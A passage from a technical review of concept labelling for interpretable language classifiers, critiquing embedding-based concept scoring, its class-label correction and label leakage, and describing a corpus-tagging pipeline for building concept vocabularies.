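The most direct comparison with expert labels uses images. Debole and colleagues kept the experts' concepts and used several models that link images and language to label which images showed them. For one of these, the visual question-answering model LLaVA-Phi3, precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of the experts' labels it found) varied widely between datasets. They were 0.92 and 0.66 on bird photographs, 0.69 and 0.67 on celebrity faces, and both 0.13 on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike LLaVA-Phi3's training data, since the model has surely learned what "red" means.

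The bird result may overstate how well LLaVA-Phi3 labels concepts from images. The prompt included each image's class, so the model could have inferred "black wings" from the word "crow" without using the photograph. If the expert labels were set by species, as in Koh and colleagues' version of this dataset, that inference would match them. Similarly, if a prompt states that a review is negative, a judge might infer complaints that the review doesn't contain. Leaving the class out of the prompt avoids this problem.

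Good performance on the final task does not show that the labels are right either. On the celebrity photographs, a classifier trained on LLaVA-Phi3's labels and one trained on expert labels both predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.95, but the first predicted the concepts much less accurately.

For text, how often a language model's labels agree with people's depends heavily on the concept. Ludan and colleagues asked 98 students to answer the same questions as GPT-4. For the median concept, GPT-4 matched the students' answer 89% of the time on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, but only 55% of the time on news articles that might be fake. One of the difficult concepts was "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 judged without any outside source, although the articles alone don't contain the information needed to check them.

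Newer models do well on concepts with clear definitions. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to sort research ideas by the opportunity they pursue and the method they use. The model's labels for 150 papers agreed closely with those of two of the study's authors (kappa 0.84 and 0.81). Models can also label concepts that sound vague. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people used written definitions to label 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, and a language model matched 92% of the human labels for each concept. Those examples were generated for the study, though, and envy may be less obvious in ordinary writing.

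*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives as the concepts in its classifier for hate speech and replies to it, on the grounds that language models can assess them well and people can check the results. But simple adjectives can still be contentious. The crowd workers in *Just Say No*, for example, often disagreed about "offensive".

When people disagree, it is unclear what a model's labels should match. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared two experts' ratings of emotional support on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". Two language models' agreement with the experts' average was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three. On "Endorse", the models agreed with the average better than the experts agreed with each other. The paper warns against concluding that the models were better judges, because averaging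 removes some of each expert's inconsistency and makes the target easier to match.

Even a language model that labels as well as an expert may not be good enough. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that a language model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. But overall agreement was so low that the paper considers neither human nor machine labels reliable enough to train a classifier. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) tested three language models on whether scientific terms had changed in meaning, and judged their labels too unstable to replace human ones. However, the human experts agreed with each other no more than they did with the models, so replacing the models with a single expert would not obviously have helped.

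Disagreement between models can at least show which labels are doubtful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) divided texts according to whether several language models agreed on a yes-or-no concept. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed, not far above the 50% expected from random answers. Someone training concept neurons could accept the labels on which the models agree and send the rest to people, or train on the distribution of the models' answers. Using several models multiplies the cost, so on a large dataset this may be practical only for a sample. Comparing models would also miss errors they all share, such as assuming that the article alone can settle "Fact Checking".

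## Scoring text by its similarity to a concept's name

Sun and colleagues avoid judging every pair of text and concept by processing each text and each concept's name once, then comparing the results arithmetically. They call this method *automatic concept scoring* (ACS) and used it to label all four of their classification datasets.

ACS relies on *sentence embeddings*, vectors that represent texts and lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. Sun and colleagues compute them with all-mpnet-base-v2, a small model whose training on a billion sentence pairs drew the vectors of paired sentences together and pushed others apart. If $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$ and $\mathcal{E}(c_j)$ is the embedding of the name of concept $j$, the *concept score* is

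$$s_j(x) = \mathcal{E}(c_j)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x) .$$

The embeddings have length one, so this dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A text gets one score per concept, and these scores serve as its concept labels without being thresholded into yes or no.

ACS runs the embedding model $m+k$ times for $m$ texts and $k$ concepts, as Sun and colleagues point out in their earlier paper. For DBpedia, that meant 560,476 runs, which took 1.66 hours. Llama3-8B-Instruct needed 8.75 hours for 1,000 entries, so ACS was about 3,000 times faster per entry.

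### Training neurons to match the scores

The classifier's concept layer turns each text into a vector $a$ of $k$ activations, and training makes this vector as similar as possible to the score vector $s$. The similarity measure, called *cos cubed*, comes from image classifiers built by Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. Applied to one text, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,s)=\frac{\sum_{j}(a_j-\bar a)^3\,(s_j-\bar s)^3}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}(a_j-\bar a)^6}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j}(s_j-\bar s)^6}} ,$$

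where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages over the $k$ concepts. The result lies between −1 and 1. Cubing makes the values farthest from the average count most.

Suppose a positive Yelp review praises the lobster and calls the bill steep, and the concept set has only four concepts. The scores below are invented.

| Concept | In the review? | Score | Score minus average | Cubed (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
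| amazing flavors | yes | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1,728 |
| generous portions | no | 0.34 | 0.02 | 8 |
| overpriced | yes | 0.30 | −0.02 | −8 |
| slow service | no | 0.20 | −0.12 | −1,728 |

"Generous portions" scores higher than "overpriced" because the review is mostly about food, although it never mentions portion size. A concept layer that output 1 for the two concepts in the review and 0 for the others would have a similarity of 0.70 to these scores. A layer that output 1 only for "amazing flavors" would have a similarity of 0.73, so training would favour a layer that misses the complaint about the bill. The middle two concepts barely affect the result because cubing shrinks their scores to almost zero.

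Subtracting the average also removes information. If every score in the table rose by 0.2, the training target would be the same, so the layer learns which concepts fit a review better than others but not whether any of them fits.

Oikarinen and colleagues apply the formula differently. They compare one neuron's activations with one concept's scores across all the training images, so they subtract the concept's average score over those images. Sun and colleagues instead subtract the text's average score over all the concepts. The difference matters for a name such as "good food", which is probably fairly close to every restaurant review. Subtracting the concept's average would remove that shared closeness, so only reviews that fit "good food" unusually well would score high. Subtracting the text's average keeps it, and can raise the neuron's activation even for a review of a terrible meal.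 Training ACS both ways on the same reviews would show how much harm this does.

### Related to a concept or containing it

In their earlier paper, Sun and colleagues call the score a "degree of association" between text and concept. That term is more accurate than "label" because a review can be closely related to "generous portions" without mentioning portions.

Neurons trained on similarity scores can often find roughly the right reviews. When Sun and colleagues switched off their Yelp classifier's "Overpriced" neuron, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, found that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) strongly implied "overpriced". For "Unappetizing food", the figure was 313 out of 370 (85%). However, the test covers only reviews in which the neuron was decisive, so it doesn't count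 the complaints about price that the neuron missed. Some of the other negative reviews would also pass the same check, and the test doesn't measure how many.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain why similarity can go wrong. They split an embedding into a part $\mathbf{c}$ for the property of interest and a part $\mathbf{z}$ for everything else, such as topic, style and length. For vectors of length one, the similarity of a text $x$ and a concept name $n$ is then

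$$\mathcal{E}(x)\cdot\mathcal{E}(n) = \mathbf{c}_x\cdot\mathbf{c}_n + \mathbf{z}_x\cdot\mathbf{z}_n .$$

If the second term is much larger, the score mainly reflects a shared topic. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but even if they did, it wouldn't help, because ACS adds the two terms.

Li and colleagues propose rewriting each text to keep its topic but drop the property, then subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's. For the lobster review, a language model would delete the complaint about the bill, and the fall in the "overpriced" score would become the label. This should cancel much of the topic's effect on the score, but it needs a separate rewrite for every text and concept, which brings back the language model calls that ACS was meant to avoid. The method seems more useful for checking a sample of scores than for producing them.

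### "Not overpriced"

A review that calls a restaurant "not overpriced" is on the same topic as the concept "overpriced" but says the opposite. Sentence embeddings handle negation badly, and two studies tested the model that ACS uses. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) found that the model rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

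They also ran NevIR, a benchmark of paired search queries that contrast in negation. Each query has its own matching document, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, while all-mpnet-base-v2 succeeded 8.1% of the time. A score below chance would be expected if the model largely ignores the negation and ranks the same document first for both queries. NevIR is the closest of these tests to ACS because it also matches a short text to a longer one, though its queries are fuller than a name like "Overpriced".

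*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found somewhat better results on simple cases. Given a sentence, a paraphrase and a version with negation added or removed, all-mpnet-base-v2 placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the altered version 71.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. On harder items that combine negation with antonyms, it chose the right paraphrase from three candidates 31.3% of the time, slightly below chance.

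The problem is partly due to the choice of embedding model. A newer model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model scored 81.8% on the same hard items. Further training also helps. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on 31,000 sentences, each with negated and hedged versions, its NevIR score rose to 40.6%. Its average over 56 general tasks fell from 58.8 to 57.1, but its sentiment classification improved substantially, which matters for concepts drawn from reviews.

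Tests like these can exaggerate the weakness. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) points out that reversing a sentence's meaning usually changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes most of them, so the two also differ in how much they overlap with the original. Frias wrote reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap. The best two of nine embedding setups then scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at separating them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of the two tasks had only ten pairs of each kind.

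Real reviews, however, are not matched in this way. "Not overpriced" contains the concept's name, while "the bill was steep" shares no words with it, so ACS faces the uneven comparison that Frias removed. One deployed system used similarity to check whether rewritten instructions had kept their meaning. It let through a rewrite of "withhold the study drug" as "administer the study drug" because the two had a similarity of 0.96. When its embedding model was replaced with one of the two strongest, the system did no better than chance on instructions written separately from Frias's test set. A better embedding model would probably improve ACS, but these results give little reason to expect it to solve the problem. Scoring a few hundred "not overpriced" reviews against "Overpriced" would test this directly.

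### Sarcasm, tone and long reviews

Sarcasm should be harder still, because it often reverses a statement without any word like "not". Truong and colleagues' and Cao's benchmarks don't cover it, but there is a hint of the problem in one of Sun and colleagues' neurons. Among the five film review sentences that most activated "Clever and unexpected humor" is one mocking a film for assuming that "knees in the crotch" and "elbows in the face" are funny. The sentence is about humour, but its writer didn't think the film's humour was clever. The mistake occurred even though Sun and colleagues had trained this neuron on scores corrected with class labels. How often such mistakes happen is unknown.

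Concepts of tone have a different problem, because their names describe a tone but aren't necessarily written in it. "Formal tone" is a phrase about writing style, so a slangy blog post about how to write formal letters would probably score higher than a formal letter about blocked drains. Li and colleagues list style and register among the things embeddings carry, so the information is there, but a two-word name is a poor way to extract it. Averaging the embeddings of formal texts on many topics might work better, since the topics would partly cancel out, but someone would have to find or write those texts.

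ACS uses a single embedding for the whole review, and the relevant sentence may be only a small part of a long one. A review's score can be roughly approximated as the average of its sentences' scores. If nine sentences about breakfast each score 0.15 for "overpriced" and a tenth, complaining about the bill, scores 0.65 (again invented numbers), the review scores 0.20, which is lower than the 0.30 that a one-line review might get for mentioning prices in passing.

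*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of how little a decisive word can affect a long passage's similarity score. It compares two versions of a long sentence about Fulbright grants, in which funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a single case, and it uses a different embedding model, SONAR.

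Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score would stop a complaint from being averaged away. A ten-sentence review would need ten embeddings instead of one, but this still takes far less compute than asking a language model about every concept. But it would also cause more false alarms, because a longer review has more chances to contain a sentence with a misleadingly high score.

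### Similarity scores against a language model's labels

Sun and colleagues state that classifiers trained with ACS significantly outperform those trained on a language model's labels, even before any correction of the scores. Their results support this for only one of the two backbones. The table gives the percentage of test texts classified correctly.

| Backbone | Concept labels | SST2 | Yelp Polarity | AG News | DBpedia |
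|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | ACS, uncorrected | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| RoBERTa | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-2 | ACS, uncorrected | 88.7 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 98.3 |
| GPT-2 | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 97.8 |

With RoBERTa, the language model's labels score higher than ACS on three of the four datasets, by more than two points on SST2 and Yelp and by about a tenth of a point on DBpedia. With GPT-2, ACS scores higher on all four, but its lead on DBpedia disappears when most of the final layer's weights are set to zero. The classifier then scores 97.5%, just below the 97.8% for the language model's labels. The claim holds across the table only after *automatic concept correction* (ACC), which uses each text's class to adjust its scores.

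The comparison also favoured ACS, which labelled every training text, up to 560,000 of them, while the language model labelled 1,000 per dataset. That model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, was also weaker at labelling than the GPT-4 that Ludan and colleagues had used, and much better models now exist. With RoBERTa, the language model's labels still gave better results on Yelp with 1/560 as many labelled texts, so they may well have been better per text.

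ACS's largest lead, on SST2 with GPT-2, is probably weak evidence about label quality. The same labelling procedure gave 92.7% with RoBERTa and 75.2% with GPT-2, so the gap more likely arose because GPT-2 learned poorly from only 1,000 examples.

Crowd workers favoured ACS more clearly when they rated how well the neurons fitted their names. On a scale from 1 to 5, ACS averaged 4.12 and the language model's labels averaged 2.75, but Sun and colleagues had trained the ACS neurons on corrected scores. The two methods tied at 3.47 on SST2, the smallest dataset, where 1,000 texts are about a seventh of the training data. ACS's lead on the other datasets may therefore partly reflect how much data each method had.

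Bhan and colleagues made a more even comparison. They trained both kinds of classifier with the same concepts on a few thousand texts per dataset, and used the language model Gemma-2-9B as the judge. With BERT as the backbone, accuracy on the final task differed by at most two points on the five datasets, but concept detection differed much more. The F1 score for detection on AG News was 68.8 with Gemma's labels, compared with 56.0 with ACS, and on DBpedia it was 79.5 compared with 56.0. Gemma's labels also gave higher F1 scores on the other three datasets, and on all five with a larger backbone.

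This is the best evidence here that similarity scores make worse concept labels than a language model's answers, but it probably overstates the gap. Bhan and colleagues had to convert the ACS neurons' graded outputs into yes or no, which may have made them less accurate. They also don't say clearly which labels counted as correct. If those came from Gemma, the classifier trained on Gemma's labels had an advantage. Comparing both with human labels would show how large the gap is.

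All of these results concern classifiers. Sun and colleagues note that ACS could also label data for their text generator, but they trained the generator on class labels. Using ACS there would raise a new problem, because the generator's neurons, unlike the classifier's, output a value at every token. If the whole lobster review has a single score for "overpriced", someone has to decide whether the neuron should match that score from the first word, well before the review mentions the bill. The generator's loss would also have to change to accept graded scores, because it is designed for one correct concept per text.

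Turning the scores into yes-or-no labels would require a cut-off, and a good one may be hard to find. Frias found that the best similarity cut-off for separating pairs of statements with the same meaning from pairs with opposite meanings typically shifted by about 0.26 depending on how many words the two statements shared.

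## Correcting similarity scores with class labels

Similarity scores often fail to separate "overpriced" from "not overpriced", but in a review dataset the reviewer's overall verdict can help. A positive review that mentions prices is more likely to be praising them. Sun and colleagues use this verdict in automatic concept correction (ACC), which adjusts the ACS scores before training.

Because ChatGPT listed the concepts one class at a time, every concept belongs to a class. "Overpriced", for instance, comes from the prompt about negative reviews. If $\mathcal{M}(c_j)$ is the class of concept $j$ and $y$ is the class of text $x$, the corrected score is

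$$s^{\text{ACC}}_j(x)=\begin{cases} s_j(x) & \text{if } s_j(x)>0 \text{ and } \mathcal{M}(c_j)=y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ACC keeps a score only if it is positive and its concept belongs to the text's own class. This takes almost no time and requires no further queries to ChatGPT. It uses class labels only for the training texts, so the classifier must still predict the class of each test text.

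The invented scores show how ACC can affect a mixed text, in this case the positive review that praises the lobster but calls the bill steep.

| Concept | In the review? | Concept's class | ACS score | After ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing flavors | yes | positive | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| generous portions | no | positive | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| overpriced | yes | negative | 0.30 | 0 |
| slow service | no | negative | 0.20 | 0 |

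ACC rightly removes "slow service", but it also removes "overpriced", which is true of the review, and keeps "generous portions", which isn't. The correction changes what the concept layer learns. For a layer that activated for the two concepts actually in the review, the cos cubed similarity to the scores would fall from 0.70 before the correction to 0.32 after it. For a layer that activated for the two positive-class concepts, it would rise from 0.71 to 0.89. If the reviewer had given a negative rating, ACC would have kept "overpriced" and removed "amazing flavors".

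ACC's assumption suits some datasets better than others. Many DBpedia concepts, such as "the artist's born date" and its counterpart for athletes, name their class. An embedding model may struggle to tell these two apart in an entry about a tennis player, but ACC selects the right one. In AG News, however, "words related to country and place" is assigned to the world news class, so ACC would set its score to zero for a sports report that begins "ATHENS, Greece".

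### The gain in accuracy

In Sun and colleagues' comparisons, ACC improved the classifiers on all four datasets with both backbones. The table gives the percentage of test texts classified correctly. The fine-tuned models have no concept layer.

| Backbone | Training | SST2 | Yelp Polarity | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | ACS | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| RoBERTa | ACS with ACC | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
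| RoBERTa | ordinary fine-tuning | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |
| GPT-2 | ACS | 88.69 | 93.47 | 89.46 | 98.30 |
| GPT-2 | ACS with ACC | 90.72 | 97.26 | 92.61 | 99.18 |
| GPT-2 | ordinary fine-tuning | 91.54 | 97.62 | 94.46 | 99.11 |

The average gain is about 3.6 points with RoBERTa and 2.5 with GPT-2. On Yelp, the RoBERTa classifier's error rate falls from 6.9% to 1.9%, and it slightly outperforms the fine-tuned model. These are large improvements for a step that takes almost no extra work, so someone who only wants an accurate classifier has good reason to use ACC.

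### Better labels or a hidden class label?

Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that ACC can effectively correct inaccurate concept scores. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. The classifier predicts the class only from its concept neurons.
2. The corrected and uncorrected classifiers differ only in the scores used to train those neurons.
3. The corrected classifier is more accurate, so the corrected scores produce neurons that predict the class better.
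4. Scores that produce better predictors of the class must describe the texts more accurately.

This argument holds except for its last step, because scores can also predict the class better by containing it. After ACC, every nonzero score belongs to a concept of the text's own class, so a single nonzero score reveals whether a review is positive or negative. A layer that reproduced the corrected scores perfectly would let the final layer classify every text correctly, however badly the scores described the texts.

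Suppose Sun and colleagues had replaced each score that ACC keeps with a random positive number. "Overpriced" might then get 0.9 for a complaint about a rude waiter and 0.1 for a complaint about the bill. The concept layer could not predict these numbers from the text, so the best it could do would be to activate all the negative concepts about equally for negative reviews and all the positive ones for positive reviews. The final layer could still use these activations to classify reviews very accurately, but the neurons' names would not describe what activates them.

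ACC also changes how the backbone learns. Sun and colleagues train the backbone and the concept layer together to match the scores, and then train the final layer on the classes. The backbone therefore learns from the class labels only when ACC has built them into the scores, much as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. This would explain why accuracy rises to about the level of the fine-tuned models.

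Suppose that half of all reviews are negative, and that "overpriced" is true of 30% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones. Correct yes-or-no labels for "overpriced" would then carry about 0.05 bits of information about the class, where 1 bit would determine it completely. ACC can only make these labels less accurate, by deleting true complaints from positive reviews. Yet afterwards they would carry about 0.17 bits, since every remaining "yes" would indicate a negative review. The effect is even greater with similarity scores. If every negative review has a positive score for "overpriced", the corrected score carries the full 1 bit. By Parisini and colleagues' definition of leakage, the label itself would have leaked before any training.

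An experiment on image classifiers supports this explanation. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested VLG-CBM, a method that assigns each concept to particular classes and uses an object detector to look for it only in images of those classes. They replaced the concepts with random words and trained the classifier on photographs of 200 bird species. It still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two of the words per prediction. When the detector looked for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words when each prediction relied on only a few.

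ACC and VLG-CBM both allow a concept to be positive only in its own class, although ACC uses graded scores and Sun and colleagues' datasets have between two and 14 classes rather than 200. De Santis and colleagues blame this restriction to one class, pointing out that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class.

Random words can also do well as concepts without ACC. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier findings that a dense final layer can recover the backbone's features once the number of concepts reaches about half the number of backbone dimensions. RoBERTa has 768 dimensions and the DBpedia classifier has 476 concepts, so high accuracy on DBpedia may be weak evidence about its concepts even without ACC.

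The neurons in Sun and colleagues' corrected classifiers are clearly not random, however. All five of the reviews that most activated "Good breakfast options" are about breakfast. ACC leaves the scores within a class unchanged, so it keeps whatever ACS captured about the topic. It may be better to describe a corrected score as a measure of topic similarity, with the verdict on that topic taken from the review's class. There is good reason to think that ACC improves some labels. Mentions of prices in negative reviews are usually complaints, and ACC should also remove many false scores from positive reviews that say "not overpriced".

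It works less well when a review's complaint is about something else. Of the five reviews that most activated "Unattractive store layout", about two complain about layout, while the others mostly express dislike of a shop or mall. ACC also cannot correct errors between concepts of the same class. For a review complaining that a $25 haircut had gone up to $32, the corrected classifier's top five explanations included "Excessive fees", but also "Excessive ads" and "No valet service".

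### Checks that would settle the question

The most direct check would be to ask people which concepts a few hundred texts contain, then compare their answers with the activations of neurons trained with and without ACC. Results for concepts outside the text's class should be reported separately. If a positive review contains one of 100 negative concepts, setting all 100 to zero is correct for 99 of them but misses the one that is present.

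Applying ACC to random positive scores would be cheaper, since it needs no annotators. If a Yelp classifier trained this way reached about 98% accuracy, the gain would not be evidence of the quality of the concept labels. If it stayed near the uncorrected 93%, the explanation given here would be wrong.

Human labels would also make it possible to measure how much of the accuracy comes from leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

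$$\Lambda=\max(\text{Acc}_{\text{model}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{optimal}},\,0),$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. If that predictor could classify 95% of Yelp reviews, at least three points of the corrected classifier's 98.06% would have to come from something else. Debole and colleagues suggest a finer comparison. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, and start with the weakest. If a handful of weak concepts predict the class much better through the model's neurons than through their true labels, the neurons are carrying extra information.

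Another test is to correct the neurons by hand. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tried this on an image dataset of skin lesions and another of birds. Setting every concept to its annotated value raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on human labels but lowered the accuracy of those trained on similarity scores. ACC could make this problem worse, because its training scores for "overpriced" are never above zero in a positive review. A user who correctly switches the neuron on for the lobster review would therefore push the prediction towards "negative".

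### What the crowd workers rated

Crowd workers preferred ACS neurons to neurons trained on a language model's labels, and the ACS neurons they rated had been trained on corrected scores. The workers saw each neuron's name and the five texts that activated it most. The table gives their average ratings out of 5.

| Neurons trained on | SST2 | Yelp Polarity | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
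| ACS with ACC | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct labels | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

The study was small. The workers rated only the five most strongly activated neurons per dataset, and three workers answered each question, so each dataset's figure is an average of 15 ratings. For the corrected classifiers, the workers rated 20 of 1,148 neurons, which were probably among the better ones.

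Neither version of the paper reports this rating for an uncorrected classifier, so the ratings do not show whether ACC helped. In their earlier version, Sun and colleagues list an uncorrected classifier among the models they evaluated, but report ratings only for the corrected classifier (4.03) and for randomly chosen texts (3.15). A larger survey gave 3.92 and 3.08. The scores for random texts exceed even the 2.75 that the later version reports for neurons trained on the language model's labels, which suggests that ratings from different surveys are hard to compare.

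A fairer baseline would use random texts from the concept's own class. Five random negative reviews would probably seem to fit "Unprofessional service" better than five random reviews of any kind, so a neuron that detected only the class could beat the existing baseline.

The earlier version does compare corrected and uncorrected classifiers on a different question. Workers saw a text, the predicted class and each classifier's top five concepts, and chose the better explanation. They preferred the corrected classifier's explanations. But ACC makes the listed concepts much more likely to agree with the predicted class, and an explanation of a "negative" prediction that lists only complaints looks sensible even if the reviewer made none of them. Hiding the predicted class and asking workers only whether each concept is in the text would avoid this problem.

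### Switching off "overpriced"

When Sun and colleagues switched off the "Overpriced" neuron, the predictions for 2,726 reviews changed to positive. Of those reviews, 79% strongly implied "overpriced", which is some evidence that the neuron carries information beyond the class. In one of them, a customer loved the lobster tails but called the prices "RIDICULOUS". With the neuron off, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" dominated the prediction.

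If a neuron detected only negative reviews, its share would be no higher than the share among negative reviews in general, which is unknown but probably lower than the one measured. Sun and colleagues don't repeat the test without ACC, so it can't show whether the correction made the neuron better or worse.

The model used for checking found no strong sign of "overpriced" in the other 564 reviews, as we would expect from leakage. During training, a negative review about a rude waiter keeps any positive score it has for "overpriced", so the neuron can become a general sign of dissatisfaction. Some of the 564 may instead be complaints about price that the checking model missed, and reading a sample would help distinguish these from leakage.

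Removing the neuron also introduces errors. The corrected Yelp classifiers get about 2% of the 38,000 test reviews wrong, or roughly 750. Even if all of those were among the 2,726 predictions that changed, nearly 2,000 must have gone from right to wrong. That may be acceptable to a user who wants to ignore prices, since the reviewers' verdicts took prices into account. It would be a fault if the neuron also encoded complaints about service.

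### Text without a class

ACC needs a class for every text and every concept, but most of the text used to train a language model comes with neither. A paragraph from a novel or a forum post isn't an example of "negative review" or "business news", and a concept such as "formal tone" could occur in any kind of writing. Inventing classes would not help much, because if a web page were classed as "cooking", ACC would delete every chemistry concept from it, even in a passage explaining why bread rises.

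A language model can recheck the similarity scores without class labels. Madsen and colleagues use one this way to evaluate concept labels. The model receives a chunk of text and a short description of each candidate concept, and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each concept is present. The lowest rating covers text that "merely uses related vocabulary", which similarity scores tend to rate too highly.

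Rechecking every pair of text and concept would require the labelling that ACS avoids, but the scores can help narrow down which pairs to check. De Santis and colleagues do something similar with images. For each concept, they take up to 500 images that a related unit in another network responds to and an equal number that it doesn't, half of them chosen to look similar to the first group. A model that reads images then labels about 1,000 images per concept, drawn from a mix of classes so that no concept becomes tied to a single class. For Yelp's 248 concepts, this approach would take 248,000 judgements instead of 139 million. Sun and colleagues needed the same number to label 1,000 reviews for every concept, but this approach would provide far more examples of rare concepts. Checking the high-scoring texts would reveal false alarms, and checking the others would reveal some of the concepts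 that ACS missed.

The language model will make mistakes too. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's answers matched human labels for the bird photographs 69% of the time when it judged 25 images at once and 74% when it judged them one at a time, although the human labels were themselves noisy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a bird classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels for each species reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for one trained on expert labels.

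People could audit a sample of labels to find out how serious such errors are. By checking 400 randomly chosen labels for one concept, they could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. At the rate Abraham and colleagues paid, five opinions on each label would cost $70 per concept, or about $17,000 for all 248. An audit of this size would correct few labels, but it could identify concepts to rename, relabel or drop.

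The audited labels could also train a correction. A simple version would estimate the probability that text $x$ contains concept $j$ as

$$p_j(x)=\sigma\big(\alpha_j+\beta_j\,s_j(x)+\gamma_j\,m_j(x)\big),$$

where $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the concept belongs to the text's class and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The audited labels determine $\alpha_j$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_j$. ACC in effect assumes that a concept never occurs outside its class, whereas this version would learn from the audit how often positive reviews complain about prices. For text without classes, the last term drops out.

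The remaining correction can fix a concept whose scores are too high or too low everywhere, but it cannot change which texts rank highest. If "not overpriced" scores above "the bill was steep" before the correction, it still will afterwards. Changing the ranking requires a correction that uses the text itself, such as a small classifier trained on the audited texts' full embeddings. This would need more labels because it has many more weights to learn. *REC-CBM* (2026), which concerns the grading of open-ended answers, notes that earlier extensions of concept bottleneck models allow for uncertain predictions but don't model measurement error as psychometrics does. A measurement-error model for similarity scores would have to allow for errors that depend on the wording, since a review that denies being overcharged can have the same score as one that complains about it.

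## Concept vocabularies drawn from a training corpus

The methods described so far start with a dataset on one kind of text, such as restaurant reviews, and often with a class for every text. A pretraining corpus, the large general collection of text from which a language model first learns, mixes many kinds of text and does not label each text with a class. The corpus for Steerling-8B has about 1.5 trillion tokens, which Madsen and colleagues divide into about 11 billion chunks, or short runs of sentences, and their vocabulary has 33,732 concepts. Asking a language model about every pair of chunk and concept would take about 370 trillion judgements, or 780,000 years at the speed of Sun and colleagues' setup.

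Madsen and colleagues instead built Atlas, a system that finds concepts in the text and trains a small model to recognise them. They work for Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B and describes itself as a "product-focused research company". The company has a commercial interest in the quality of these labels and also carried out the evaluations described below.

### From documents to tags

The first stage uses a sample of 6.6 million documents, balanced across web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program joins consecutive sentences until they reach 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, where one idea often takes more space. This gives 44 million chunks. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open language model, then describes each chunk with 10 to 15 short, free-form *tags*. For web text, the tags cover the main topic, purpose, tone, and minor details.

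Madsen and colleagues tag chunks rather than whole documents because the content can change within a document. In one web document about Pokémon, the first chunk explains how a game calculates the odds of finding a rare creature, and has tags such as "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". The second retells an episode of the television series, and has tags such as "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". If the whole document had one set of tags, the passage about odds would also be tagged "fishing-techniques".

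Free tagging needs one query per chunk, regardless of how many concepts the vocabulary ends up with. For this sample, that means 44 million queries instead of about 1.5 trillion judgements. But a missing tag is only weak evidence that a concept is absent. A "no" to "does this text complain about prices?" is a direct judgement about that concept, whereas Mistral may omit a tag that applies.

Madsen and colleagues chose Mistral mainly because it kept to the required format. A failure rate of 1% would have spoiled 440,000 chunks. Microsoft's Phi models got stuck repeating themselves, and Qwen2.5-7B often filled in the wrong number of fields. Mistral produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct, but only about a million distinct tags appeared more than 15 times.

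### From tags to concepts

Many of these tags mean nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet", "missing dog" and "missing pet incident". The second stage groups them in five steps:

1. The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, which ACS also uses, turns each distinct tag into a vector.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into 80,000 clusters, a number that Madsen and colleagues chose after trying others. It assigns each tag to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its tags, and repeats.
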